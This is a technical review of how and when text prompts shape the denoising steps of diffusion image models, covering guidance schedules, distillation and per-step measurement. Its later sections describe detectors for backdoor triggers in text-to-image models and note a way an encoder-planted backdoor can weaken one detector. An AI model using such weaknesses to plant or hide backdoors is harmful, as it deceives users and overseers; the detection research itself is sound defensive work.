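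The distance between the two alternatives has a far greater effect. Suppose 100 numbers all switch between −1 and +1 together and the noisy values are all exactly 1. The alternatives are now 20 apart instead of 2, and the same pattern appears at noise levels ten times as high, with the largest difference in predicted noise near σ = 11. A feature that changes many pixels at once is therefore settled early in sampling, while each pixel is still mostly noise.

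### Generation as a series of choices

Physicists had already studied this kind of choice, for example in magnets. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analysed the same data set of −1 and +1, with equal probabilities and no prompt. They described denoising as the motion of a ball in a landscape that changes shape. At high noise there is one valley, centred on zero. Later the centre rises into a ridge with a valley on either side, and the ball rolls into one of them. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the landscape is symmetric but the ball ends up on one side.

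The ridge appears when the weight of the clean data, √ᾱₜ, reaches √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.644, or σ ≈ 1.19. This is close to the peak in the worked example, partly by coincidence, since the peak also depends on the prompts' probabilities and on the noisy value. But both occur near this noise level because a small push makes the most difference there. Earlier, the single valley pulls random fluctuations back to the centre, and later, each valley keeps the samples already in it from leaving.

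Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, extended the idea to data with many dimensions and two classes, such as pandas and seashores. They call the point at which a run commits to a class speciation, and they predict it from the data's covariance matrix. Let Λ be the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. They assume that this is also the direction that separates the classes. Speciation happens when

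Λ · e^(−2t) = 1

Here t is a continuous time that increases with the noise. The sample's class becomes fixed when the noise level σ drops to about √Λ, the spread of the data along that direction.

To test the prediction, Biroli and colleagues trained models on pairs of classes from several image collections. They ran each model to some noise level, made two copies of the partly denoised image, and finished denoising each with separate random noise. Copies made well before the predicted point ended up in the same class about half the time, as expected by chance, while those made well after it nearly always did. When the researchers rescaled time by the predicted value, the curves showing how often the copies matched looked much alike for handwritten digits, small photographs and larger scenes.

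The panda and seashore images also show the effect of distance. Λ was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32 pixels, about four times as large. Doubling the resolution therefore doubled the noise level at which the model should settle on a panda or a seashore, from about 1.7 to 3.5.

A small patch of an image should reveal the class only at lower noise levels than the whole image does, because it has fewer pixels. In *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with crops of ImageNet photographs. In their theory, the choice of class during generation begins at the noise level where the whole image first contains information about the class and ends at the lower level where even a small patch identifies it. They proved that denoising a patch requires distant parts of the image only at noise levels within this range. The proof assumes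 that the class accounts for some of the correlation between distant parts, as when stripes in one corner of a zebra photograph predict stripes in another.

### Why the choice ends the prompt's influence

Once the noisy image makes the class clear, a prompt that names only the class barely changes the prediction. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a calculation much like the theorem's, but with classes in place of images. The prediction without a prompt is an average of the predictions for each class, weighted by how probable each class is given the noisy image. When one class has nearly all the probability, that average is almost the same as the prediction for that class, so the text-conditional noise difference is close to zero.

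For two classes centred on +m and −m, the difference at high noise is proportional to

m · e^(−t) · (c − tanh(x · m · e^(−t)))

where c is +1 or −1 depending on the class requested. The factor e^(−t) makes the difference small at the start, when the noise hides the classes. The bracket goes to zero once the noisy image clearly belongs to the requested class. In between there is a peak, as in the worked example.

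Yi and colleagues make a related argument from Bayes' rule. The noise difference is proportional to the gradient of log p(prompt | xₜ), which measures how much a small change to the latent would improve its fit with the prompt. Once the fit is good, the gradient is small. They measured the difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it shrank over the 50 denoising steps. The same rule also implies a small gradient when the latent is so noisy that no small change could reveal a match, but they don't discuss this case.

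The explanation by classes differs from the theorem in an important way: it doesn't need the noisy image to single out one training image. Biroli and colleagues treat that as a separate and later event, which they call collapse. In their example with two Gaussian classes, it happens at

σ = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

where s is the spread within each class, n the number of training images and d the number of values in each image. Delaying collapse requires a number of images that grows exponentially with d. An ideal model then reproduces one of its training images exactly. Real networks usually avoid this because they learn only a smoothed version of the ideal prediction, and to observe collapse at all, Biroli and colleagues had to keep their training sets down to 200 or 2,000 images.

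Most pictures from Stable Diffusion are not copies of training images, so the theorem's mechanism can't be the usual reason that prompts lose influence in that model. The choice of class is a better candidate. If so, broad prompts should lose influence earlier than prompts that also specify details.

### Critical windows in Stable Diffusion

A real prompt involves many choices. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) proved results for data with nested groups, such as brown cats within cats within animals. In their example, if a picture of a brown cat is given a little noise and then denoised, the result is still a brown cat. With more noise it could be a cat of any colour, and with even more it could be any animal. A critical window is the narrow range of noise levels in which a feature changes from preserved to random.

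The position of each window depends mainly on the logarithm of the distance between alternatives. A feature is settled when the noise level σ is of the same order as that distance. Li and Chen illustrate this with four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Whether a sample ends up in the left or right pair is settled when σ is in the tens of thousands, and which member of the pair it ends up in is settled when σ is in the hundreds. Their proof assumes a perfect model and well-separated groups, each with a single peak. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover features that vary continuously, such as height or an exact shade of colour.

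They also ran the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1. One test used 250 images from a single prompt for a brightly coloured car in an empty street, with 500 steps of the original DDPM sampler. Another used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and 100 steps. CLIP labelled the images before and after. The last column matches timesteps to convert their results to the scale of the 50-step DDIM run used earlier.

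| Feature | Noise added when agreement fell sharply | Approximate step of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background of the car | 480 to 490 of 500 | 1 to 2 |
| Size of the car | 470 to 490 of 500 | 1 to 3 |
| Colour intensity of the car | 450 to 470 of 500 | 3 to 5 |
| Gender of the technician | 80 to 84 of 100 | 8 to 10 |

Agreement fell by only 25 per cent on the background and 15 per cent on size, but on gender it fell from over 80 per cent to about 50, which is chance. The experiment shows when a feature stops being random, but not when the prompt acts on it. Still, the prompt can best determine a feature before that feature settles, which in these tests happened within the first 10 of 50 steps. The step numbers are only a rough guide because the tests used two subjects and automatic labels.

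Other theoretical work suggests that the pattern is general. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that for two Gaussian groups, the window's width in t doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Since t is roughly the logarithm of σ at high noise, the ratio between the highest and lowest noise levels in the window stays fixed. A ratio of 2.5 covers about the first 10 steps of the 50-step run. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic rule for data made of discrete symbols. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) collects evidence that trained image models go through several such transitions in a row.

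Alternatives can even be too far apart for the prompt to affect which one is generated, because the latent still distinguishes them at the highest noise level. Two latents that differ by 0.5 at each of 64 × 64 locations are 32 apart, while Stable Diffusion's σ never exceeds about 14.6. This fits the brightness flaw that Lin and colleagues described, because a network that can infer brightness from the latent gains little from using the prompt to predict it.

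### Where the explanations disagree

All three accounts predict that the prompt's influence fades at low noise, and they are connected by the distance between alternative images. Coarse structure involves many pixels, so images that differ in coarse structure are usually far apart, and the sampler chooses between them at high noise. The frequency account can be seen as a special case of critical windows in which the alternatives differ in their low spatial frequencies.

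Frequency and distance predict different timing for colour. The paint on a car is a broad, smooth area, so by frequency alone it should settle about as early as the car's size. Li and Chen found that it settled later. Distance is a plausible explanation, because a pale car and a bright one differ only within the car's outline, whereas two backgrounds differ over most of the picture. Results from a single prompt can't establish this, but if distance determines timing, when a prompt has its effect depends on how much of the latent it changes and by how much, regardless of spatial frequency.

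The accounts also differ about the very first steps. In the frequency account, the coarsest structure emerges during these steps, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the prompt's influence then. Symmetry breaking implies that steps well before the first choice hardly matter, because their fluctuations die out while there is still only one valley.

Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models that generate images without a prompt. When they skipped early steps and started from plain noise, image quality stayed about the same up to some point, then dropped sharply as they skipped more. They then tried starting from Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the noisy training images. On small face images with a 10-step DDPM run, starting this way at timestep 400 gave an FID of 23.8, against 36.7 for the normal start at 900. The fitted noise supplied some of the coarse structure that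 the skipped steps would have produced, so those steps do have an effect, but a simple statistical fit can replace most of it.

Whether a model has early steps before any image feature is settled depends on where its noise schedule starts relative to the point at which the first feature settles. In Li and Chen's tests of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the background settled almost immediately, while the gender of the technician in the image remained undetermined for several steps.

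In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found an even larger contrast between two transformer models. They added noise to finished images, denoised them without conditioning, and checked whether the class stayed the same. With t = 0 for a clean image and t = 1 for pure noise, DiT-XL, which generates ImageNet classes, began to lose the class near t = 0.5, while Stable Diffusion 3 Medium lost it only very close to t = 1. The two scales don't match exactly, because the models mix image and noise differently, but DiT-XL clearly determines the class much later in its sampling run. When Zhang and colleagues gave DiT-XL the class for only a tenth of the run, it most often produced an image of that class if the conditioning came at about t = 0.4 to 0.5.

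Zhang and colleagues suggest that the class is determined earlier in Stable Diffusion 3 than in DiT-XL because Stable Diffusion 3 is the stronger model and can recover the class from noisier images. Distance could also contribute, since they ran Stable Diffusion 3 at 512 × 512 pixels and DiT-XL at 256 × 256.

DiT-XL also departs from the theory in that its predictions with and without the class differed most near t = 0.2, well after the class was settled. An ideal model that represents only the classes would show almost no difference by then. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network uses the class after it is no longer needed. Part of the shift may come from their measure, the score, which is the predicted noise divided by the noise's weight in the mixture. Dividing by that weight exaggerates differences at low noise. Either way, the step where the prompt most changes a network's output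 may not be the step where it most affects the final picture.

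## Is it always the first steps, and in every model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from runs of 25 or 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which use U-Nets. Research on guidance seems to contradict it, because strengthening the prompt's effect in the first steps often makes images worse. Newer models differ in architecture, noise schedule and number of steps, and each can change which steps count as early.

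### Guidance does harm at the highest noise levels

Guidance normally has the same weight w at every step. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) used the full weight only within a chosen range of σ and set w = 1 at all other steps. They searched for the range and weight with the best FID on three models that generate ImageNet classes at 512 × 512 pixels.

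| Model and number of steps | FID, guidance at every step | FID, guidance in the best range | Best range of σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDM2-S (U-Net), 32 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28 to 2.90 |
| EDM2-XXL (U-Net), 32 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19 to 1.61 |
| DiT-XL/2 (transformer), 250 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34 to 1.02 |

For EDM2-XXL, which starts at σ = 80, the best guidance range covers only steps 18 to 23 of 32. Extending guidance to higher noise levels worsened the FID, while extending it to lower ones brought no further benefit, so switching it off there just saves time. When the researchers halved or doubled the number of steps for EDM2-S, the best range of σ stayed the same, which suggests that it depends on the noise level rather than the step number.

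They also worked through a one-dimensional example with perfect denoisers, so errors by a trained network can't explain the result. Guidance with w = 6 at every noise level almost entirely eliminated one of the two peaks in the data, and turning guidance off at high noise restored it.

For Stable Diffusion XL, a U-Net that generates images from text, they chose the range by eye. Their settings amount to w = 1 for the first 10 of 32 steps, w = 16 for the next 16 and w = 1 for the last 6. With a high weight at every step, the images for a prompt converged on a few similar compositions with oversaturated colours. Raising the weight only in the middle steps sharpened the details and left the composition mostly unchanged.

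### An early prompt helps, but exaggerating it hurts

These results are compatible with the prompt being important at step 1, because the two sets of experiments compare different guidance weights. Yi and colleagues withheld the prompt from the first steps, so they compared w = 0 with w = 7.5. Kynkäänniemi's group compared higher weights with w = 1, where the prompt still has an effect but guidance doesn't amplify it. The prompt can therefore be necessary in the early steps even if amplifying its effect there makes the images worse.

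*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) describes adding noise to a finished image up to t = 0.96, where 1 is pure noise, and then denoising it with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and a new prompt in 20 steps. Even without guidance (w = 1), the result followed the new prompt and lost the original picture. The prompt was also present at all the later steps, so those steps may have contributed.

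*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains why exaggeration does so much damage early. Many different images fit a prompt, and at high noise the network can't yet distinguish between them, so its prediction points towards their average. In the paper's calculation, the average over all possible images is zero, and guidance with weight w pulls the sample towards w times the prompt's average. By the time the noise is low enough for different kinds of image to separate, most samples are in a region that leads to the most common kind.

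A proof for a mixture of two Gaussian groups shows that some positions still lead to the rarer group, however large the guidance weight w is, but strong early guidance makes samples less likely to reach them. A similar pattern appeared in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Strong early guidance produced mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied rooms.

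Too much early guidance can make an image match its prompt less well. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) show this in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, using Stable Diffusion XL and the prompt "a photo of four cups". With a constant guidance weight of 9, an ambiguous dark area became a fifth cup early in the run, and later steps refined the cup instead of removing it. With weaker early guidance, the dark area faded and the picture had four cups. In another example, they applied strong guidance only at high, middle or low noise. High-noise guidance changed the layout most, and low-noise guidance mainly changed details.

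These experiments support the idea that early steps have a large effect on layout, but not that a stronger prompt signal is always better during those steps.

### The best schedule depends on the model and the weight

Several later methods also use weak guidance at first and stronger guidance in the middle. Chen and colleagues learned a guidance weight for each step from an objective that rewards matching the prompt and penalises straying from the original data. For both Stable Diffusion XL and an ImageNet model, the learned guidance was relatively weak at high noise, stronger in parts of the middle, and active at some low noise levels. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) applies the same principle when training few-step models, by switching guidance off in the noisiest 30 per cent of the time range.

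The large FID gains on ImageNet don't carry over directly to text prompts. Chen's group compared schedules on Stable Diffusion XL with 40 Euler steps and a mean weight of about 7. Limited-range guidance had an FID of 25.5, slightly worse than the 25.1 of constant guidance, and the learned schedule had 24.7. Limited-range guidance also had a lower CLIP score, 0.356 compared with 0.361 for the other two, but it produced more varied images for the same prompt.

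The harm from constant guidance also depends on its weight, w. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 10 network evaluations, Jin and colleagues compared constant guidance with a schedule that rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. At w = 9, the schedule raised the score on ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences, from 0.22 to 0.93. At w = 3, the schedule did not help, scoring 0.86 against 0.89 for constant guidance. With 20 evaluations, constant guidance at w = 9 scored 0.82 instead of 0.22, which suggests that large steps caused part of the damage.

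The best weights may also vary by prompt. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) reports large differences between the weights learned for different MS-COCO captions, but the resulting scores were close to those of a schedule chosen by hand.

### PixArt-Alpha seems to need the prompt for longer

When Yi and colleagues removed the prompt partway through denoising, PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer, looked like an exception. Removing the prompt for the last 30 of 50 DDIM steps lowered text-image similarity from 28.16 to 19.64 on PixArt-Alpha, but only from 31.04 to 30.49 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

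The next table extends the earlier calculation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to PixArt-Alpha. It shows what share of the prompt's total gain in similarity each model kept when it had the prompt for only the first part of the run.

| Model and sampler | Prompt for first 20% of steps | First 40% | First 60% | First 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM, 50 steps | 80% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
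| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPM-Solver, 25 steps | 71% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| PixArt-Alpha, DDIM, 50 steps | 3% | 37% | 82% | 99% |
| PixArt-Alpha, DPM-Solver, 25 steps | 36% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The sampler matters. When PixArt-Alpha received the prompt for the first 40 per cent of the run, it kept 37 per cent of the gain with DDIM but 92 per cent with DPM-Solver. Even with the prompt throughout, its similarity score was lower with DDIM (28.16) than with DPM-Solver (30.73), while Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored about 31 with both. The drop to 19.64 therefore reflects this pairing of model and sampler, and it would be a mistake to treat it as typical of transformers.

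The noise schedule probably explains much of the remaining difference. PixArt-Alpha's released settings use the linear schedule from Ho and colleagues' original diffusion paper, which reaches far higher noise levels than Stable Diffusion's. With evenly spaced timesteps, σ is still about 26 after a fifth of the run and about 6 after two fifths, compared with about 5 and 2.3 for Stable Diffusion.

If Yi and colleagues kept those settings, comparing the models at similar noise levels is fairer. With DPM-Solver, PixArt-Alpha had 92 per cent of its gain by σ ≈ 6, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 71 per cent by σ ≈ 5. By this measure, PixArt-Alpha only seems late because it spends more of its steps at noise levels where the prompt has not yet had much effect on the final picture. The DDIM result is still low at the same noise level, so the schedule can't explain it.

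Joint attention can't be the cause either. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), PixArt-Alpha kept conventional cross-attention, and joint attention arrived with Stable Diffusion 3. PixArt-Alpha encodes prompts with T5 instead of CLIP, which may contribute, but these runs don't separate the encoder's effect from that of the rest of the model.

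### Newer transformers settle the main content early

Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image are transformers trained with flow matching, the family of methods that includes rectified flow. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) measured when the main content of an image appears in recent versions of these models. At each denoising step, they calculated the model's estimate of the clean image and the CLIP similarity between that estimate and the prompt. The similarity rose steeply and then levelled off. They took the bend in the curve as the point at which the layout is in place.

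The bend came 11 per cent of the way through sampling for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent for FLUX.2-dev, or roughly steps 6, 7 and 11 of a 50-step run. So these transformers seem to establish the main content about as early as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does, or earlier.

This is weaker evidence than removing the prompt, because it shows only when the estimate starts to match the text. The model might still need the prompt afterwards to preserve that match. Yu and Lu define the bend as the point of greatest curvature, so its exact location also depends on how the two axes are scaled.

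Individual features can settle later than the overall content. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) describes objects generally coming first, then the relations between them, then attributes. Its method adds the attribute part of the prompt only once the cross-attention has stopped changing much. A prompt's last few adjectives may therefore have their main effect well after the bend in the CLIP curve.

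Even models of the same general type can use their conditioning differently. *DiTailed* compares image-editing models that take a reference picture as well as text. In the FLUX models, the part of the network that carries the reference picture represented that picture throughout denoising. In the Qwen models, at the highest noise levels, the same part already contained a prediction of the final image, most noticeably in a version distilled to 8 steps.

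### A shifted schedule puts more steps at high noise

Flow-matching models measure noise in a way that makes their numbers hard to compare with Stable Diffusion 1.5's. They mix a clean latent x₀ and noise ε as

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

so t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean image. Dividing by 1 − t converts this to the noise level used in the earlier sections, σ = t/(1 − t). At t = 0.9, σ is already 9.

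The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 also shifted the schedule to suit larger images. If u is the evenly spaced time, falling from 1 to 0 as sampling goes on, the sampler uses

t = s · u / (1 + (s − 1) · u)

They chose s = 3 for images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. As Biroli and colleagues' theory predicts, a model determines broad features at higher noise levels when an image has more pixels, so the sampler should take more steps at those levels.

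| Noise weight t | Noise level σ | Part of the run completed, no shift | Part completed, s = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.87 | 6.7 | 13% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 75% |

So in a 50-step run, the sampler reaches t = 0.9 after 5 steps without the shift and after 12 or 13 with it. "The first 5 of 50 steps" therefore covers quite different stages of generation in the two cases.

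*Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving noise levels directly. The study divides images from FLUX.1-dev into bands from coarse to fine and measures when each band settles. The two coarsest bands were half settled at t above 0.95 and the next two at t above 0.9, but the finest did not reach that point until t was below 0.87. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were in place at t ≈ 0.97, and an orb in her hand appeared by about 0.9.

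FLUX.1-dev adjusts its shift to the image size, so the table's percentages fit it only approximately. But the coarsest bands clearly settle at higher noise levels than Stable Diffusion 1.5 ever uses. Larger images and a different latent space could both contribute.

### When one step does the work of many

Distillation trains a fast model to produce in a few steps what a slower one produces in dozens. Gandikota and Bau (2025) studied several distilled versions of Stable Diffusion XL in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*. They generated images from MS-COCO captions and compared the clean-image estimate at each step with the finished picture, using DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people. The distilled models had most of the final structure after a single step, while the original model needed about 30 per cent of its steps to reach the same point.

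A single step in a distilled model covers a wide range of noise levels. If a four-step run spaces its timesteps evenly, the first step lowers σ from 14.6 to about 4, which takes a normal 50-step run about 12 steps.

Gandikota and Bau then intervened in the first step of a four-step model called DMD2, either giving that step to the original model or skipping it:

| Method | Steps | FID | CLIP score |
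| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Stable Diffusion XL | 50 | 12.74 | 31.83 |
| Distilled model | 4 | 15.52 | 31.69 |
| Original model for step 1, distilled for the rest | 4 | 10.79 | 32.12 |
| Distilled model without its first step | 3 | 10.12 | 31.71 |

They also generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured how much those images differed from one another. The average DreamSim distance was 0.337 for the original model, 0.264 for the distilled one and 0.350 for the combination. Replacing one step out of four restored the lost variety, which is good evidence that the distilled first step had caused the loss. The evidence that the combination beats the original model is weaker, because it did so on three of the five prompts and the average difference is small.

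The last row of the table shows that the distilled model matched the captions just as well without its first step, so that step isn't essential for getting the subject right. The second step can apparently do the same job if it comes first. The first step is special mainly because nothing about the image is fixed yet, and in a distilled model this one step then fixes most of the structure.

Image content set in the early steps can still change. Given a prompt for a dog and a cat on a sofa, the original Stable Diffusion XL showed a cat's face in its intermediate estimate, but the finished picture had only a dog. Gandikota and Bau give this single example and do not measure how often such reversals happen.

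### How much of the layout comes from the starting noise?

The early steps fix the layout, but the prompt doesn't necessarily determine it. A prompt like "a cute puppy" doesn't specify where the puppy should sit, so its position has to come from the starting noise. Earlier experiments by He and colleagues also suggested that much of the layout comes through the latent rather than the text.

*Same Seed, Different Picture?* tests which part of the noise is responsible. It splits the starting noise into a coarse and a fine part and replaces one of them with new random values. It then compares the part of the early image estimates that is specific to the starting noise with the original run, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the fine noise was replaced, the similarity stayed between 0.86 and 0.98 on all four models tested. When the coarse noise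 was replaced, it was within 0.04 of zero and the composition was lost.

A small, coarse change to the starting noise can replace guidance. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) generated images with guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then calculated backwards to find the starting noise that would produce each image without guidance. This noise differed only slightly from the original, mostly at low frequencies. The researchers then trained a network to make such changes from the prompt and the original noise. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the adjusted noise produced images of comparable quality to guided ones in about half the time.

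Here, information from the prompt enters the image before step 1, through the starting noise. The model still receives the prompt at each step, so the adjusted noise replaces only the amplification that guidance provides. But this shows that a small change to the starting noise can largely achieve what guidance does over a whole run.

Training can also change what the starting noise contributes. *Spatially-Grounded Flow Matching* (2026) trains transformers to start from spatially structured noise instead of the usual independent random values. Object boundaries and layout then appear in the network's internal features much earlier than with standard flow matching.

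The prompt and the noise therefore do not control fixed shares of the layout. Gandikota and Bau's diversity test keeps the prompt the same and changes only the noise, so the drop from 0.337 to 0.264 means that the noise has less effect on the distilled model's images. Strong early guidance similarly draws different starting noises towards the same few compositions. In both cases the prompt controls more of the picture, and the images vary less.

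Even when runs with two different prompts start from the same noise, how much they differ can depend on that noise, so a reliable measurement of the prompt's effect in the first steps should use several starting noises.

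## How is the prompt's effect inside the network measured at each step?

Most of the experiments so far measure the prompt's influence from finished images. Screening a prompt early requires a measure that can be calculated while the image is still mostly noise, and researchers have proposed several. Some compare the network's responses to two prompts at the same step. Others compare each step with the next in a single run, but these are harder to interpret because the network's internal values change during denoising even when the prompt has no effect.

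### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. It comes from software testing, and Zhai and colleagues use it as a rough description of a network's state at one denoising step. For n neurons with outputs aᵢ(c) under prompt c and a threshold τ,

NC(c) = (number of neurons with aᵢ(c) > τ) / n

Zhai and colleagues measured a token's influence by how much the coverage changed when they masked that token. They calculated this at every generation step on four models with different backdoors, averaging over 500 prompts each time. They masked trigger tokens and ordinary tokens in triggered prompts, and ordinary tokens in clean prompts. Masking a trigger changed the coverage most, and the gap appeared in the early steps. On two of the models, masking an ordinary token in a triggered prompt hardly changed the coverage, which suggests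 that the trigger had made the rest of the prompt irrelevant.

Counting active neurons loses a lot of information. If masking a word switches off 1,000 neurons and switches on 1,000 others, the coverage stays the same. Coverage changes when a neuron barely crosses the threshold, but not when one goes from just above it to far above it. Zhai and colleagues consider the measure too coarse for judging individual prompts and use it only for averages.

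### Averaging the change in each layer

For individual prompts they use activation variation, which compares the outputs of each layer directly. Suppose a linear layer, a category that here includes the attention layers, outputs d numbers at each of N positions. Its variation between prompts c and c′ is the mean absolute difference of its outputs A:

δ(c, c′) = (1 / (N · d)) · Σ |A(c) − A(c′)|

A convolutional layer outputs D channels, each a grid of numbers covering the image. Here the program first averages each channel over the grid, which gives one number āⱼ per channel, and then compares those averages:

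δ(c, c′) = (1 / D) · Σⱼ |āⱼ(c) − āⱼ(c′)|

The total is the sum of δ over the chosen layers. Both prompts start from the same noise.

A network with one layer of each type is enough to show the calculation. The linear layer has two positions with two numbers each, and the convolutional layer has two channels with two locations each.

| Part of the network | Output under c | Output under c′ | Calculation |
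| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.15 |
| Convolutional layer, channel 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | averages 2 and 2, difference 0 |
| Convolutional layer, channel 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | averages 2 and 1.5, difference 0.5 |

The convolutional layer's variation is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, so the total is 0.40. Channel 1 adds nothing, even though its large value has moved from one side of the image to the other. A word that only moves an object could therefore add little to the convolutional part of the total. The linear layers are more sensitive to position because the formula compares them location by location.

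The total also depends on the scale of each layer's outputs. If the convolutional layer's outputs were ten times as large and the next layer divided them by ten, the network would produce the same images, but the total would rise from 0.40 to 2.65. Zhai and colleagues sum over the layers without equalising their scales, so layers with large outputs count for more. Their detector compares tokens within one prompt, which removes any factor common to all layers but not this imbalance.

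### Masking a word changes more than that word

Each token's vector also depends on the words before it, so masking one token changes every later vector too. For example, masking "blue" in "a blue bird on a branch" alters more of the encoded prompt's vectors than masking "branch" does. A large activation variation might therefore reflect a large change in the network's input rather than any special sensitivity to the word.

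To correct for this, Zhai and colleagues divide by the distance between the two encoded prompts:

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖₂

Here T is the text encoder and cₖ is the prompt with its k-th content word masked. Content words exclude very common words such as "the". Dividing the variation by the embedding distance can change which word looks most influential. If masking one word gives a variation of 0.40 and an embedding distance of 8, its value is 0.05. Another word with a variation of 0.60 and a distance of 20 has a value of 0.03.

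This division assumes that the network's response grows roughly in proportion to the change in its input, which may not hold for large changes. It also understates effects that work through the text encoder. A backdoor planted there can shift the encoded prompt a long way, and the division then removes part of the effect the detector is meant to find.

The mask also has an effect of its own. Zhai and colleagues replace the word with a padding token, which in Stable Diffusion is the end-of-sequence token. The masked prompt therefore has an end-of-sequence token in the middle, which doesn't happen in ordinary prompts. Replacing the word with a bland one such as "some" would avoid this, but would add a small meaning.

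### The difference in predicted noise

The text-conditional noise difference needs no masking. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reduce it to one number per step by taking its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then average over the first T steps:

d = (1 / T) · Σ ‖ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)‖₂

The measure has been used to find prompts that reproduce training images in Stable Diffusion 1, with 50 DDIM steps. Setting T = 1 gives a value after the first step.

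Wen and colleagues chose this measure because different prompts often produce similar layouts and colours when they share the same starting noise. They take a small difference as a sign that the starting noise controls much of the image, and a large one as a sign that the text does. This reading is plausible, but the length doesn't show what the text changes or where. Because the measure compares the prompt with an empty one, it also describes the effect of the whole prompt, not of individual words. For individual words, they calculate how strongly the length responds to a small change in each token's vector, so they don't need to mask any tokens.

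Both predictions use the same latent zₜ, so the measure isolates what the text adds at that step. Its values are harder to compare between steps because the two estimates of the clean image differ by σ times the noise difference, as in the earlier example with two values. In the 50-step DDIM run, the same noise difference therefore produces a gap between the estimates that is 23 times as large at step 1 as at step 40.

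### Reading the noise difference as information

Information theory offers a principled way to combine noise levels. Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, connect the noise difference to mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the image. For an ideal denoiser,

I(image; prompt) = ∫ E‖ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)‖² d(ln σ)

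where E is the average over real images, their captions and the noise added to them, and the integral covers all noise levels. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula follows from a general relation between noise and information. As ln σ falls, a noisy image gains information about the clean one at a rate equal to the average squared error of the best possible noise prediction. Knowing the prompt reduces this error because the prompt supplies some of that information. For ideal predictions, the reduction in average squared error equals the average squared distance between the predictions with and without the prompt. The squared noise difference at one noise level is therefore the rate at which the noisy image gains information about the prompt.

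If the prompt decides between two equally likely images, the integral is exactly one bit (about 0.69 nats), however different the images are. Making them more different only shifts that bit to higher noise levels, consistent with the theory of critical windows.

Wen and colleagues' average over steps does not estimate this integral, because it doesn't square the lengths and it weights the noise levels differently. The last 10 of the 50 steps cover almost half of the run's range of ln σ, but a plain average gives them only about a fifth of the weight. The formula also requires noisy versions of real images paired with their own captions, whereas guidance with w = 7.5 pushes the latent away from what such images look like. Calling the noise difference in an ordinary run "information" is therefore an analogy unless researchers check these conditions.

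In *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, Handke and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to object classes. They estimated how uncertain a noisy image's class still is and how fast that uncertainty changes during denoising. In a model trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate of change peaked at intermediate noise levels and vanished near the end, with timing that differed considerably between classes. The study used classes rather than text prompts, but it suggests that the first step may not be the most informative one. A first-step measurement can still be useful if it separates the prompts of interest well enough.

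### How attention changes over time

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measure how much the cross-attention map M of token i changes between adjacent steps:

Δᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t + 1) − Mᵢ(t)‖_F

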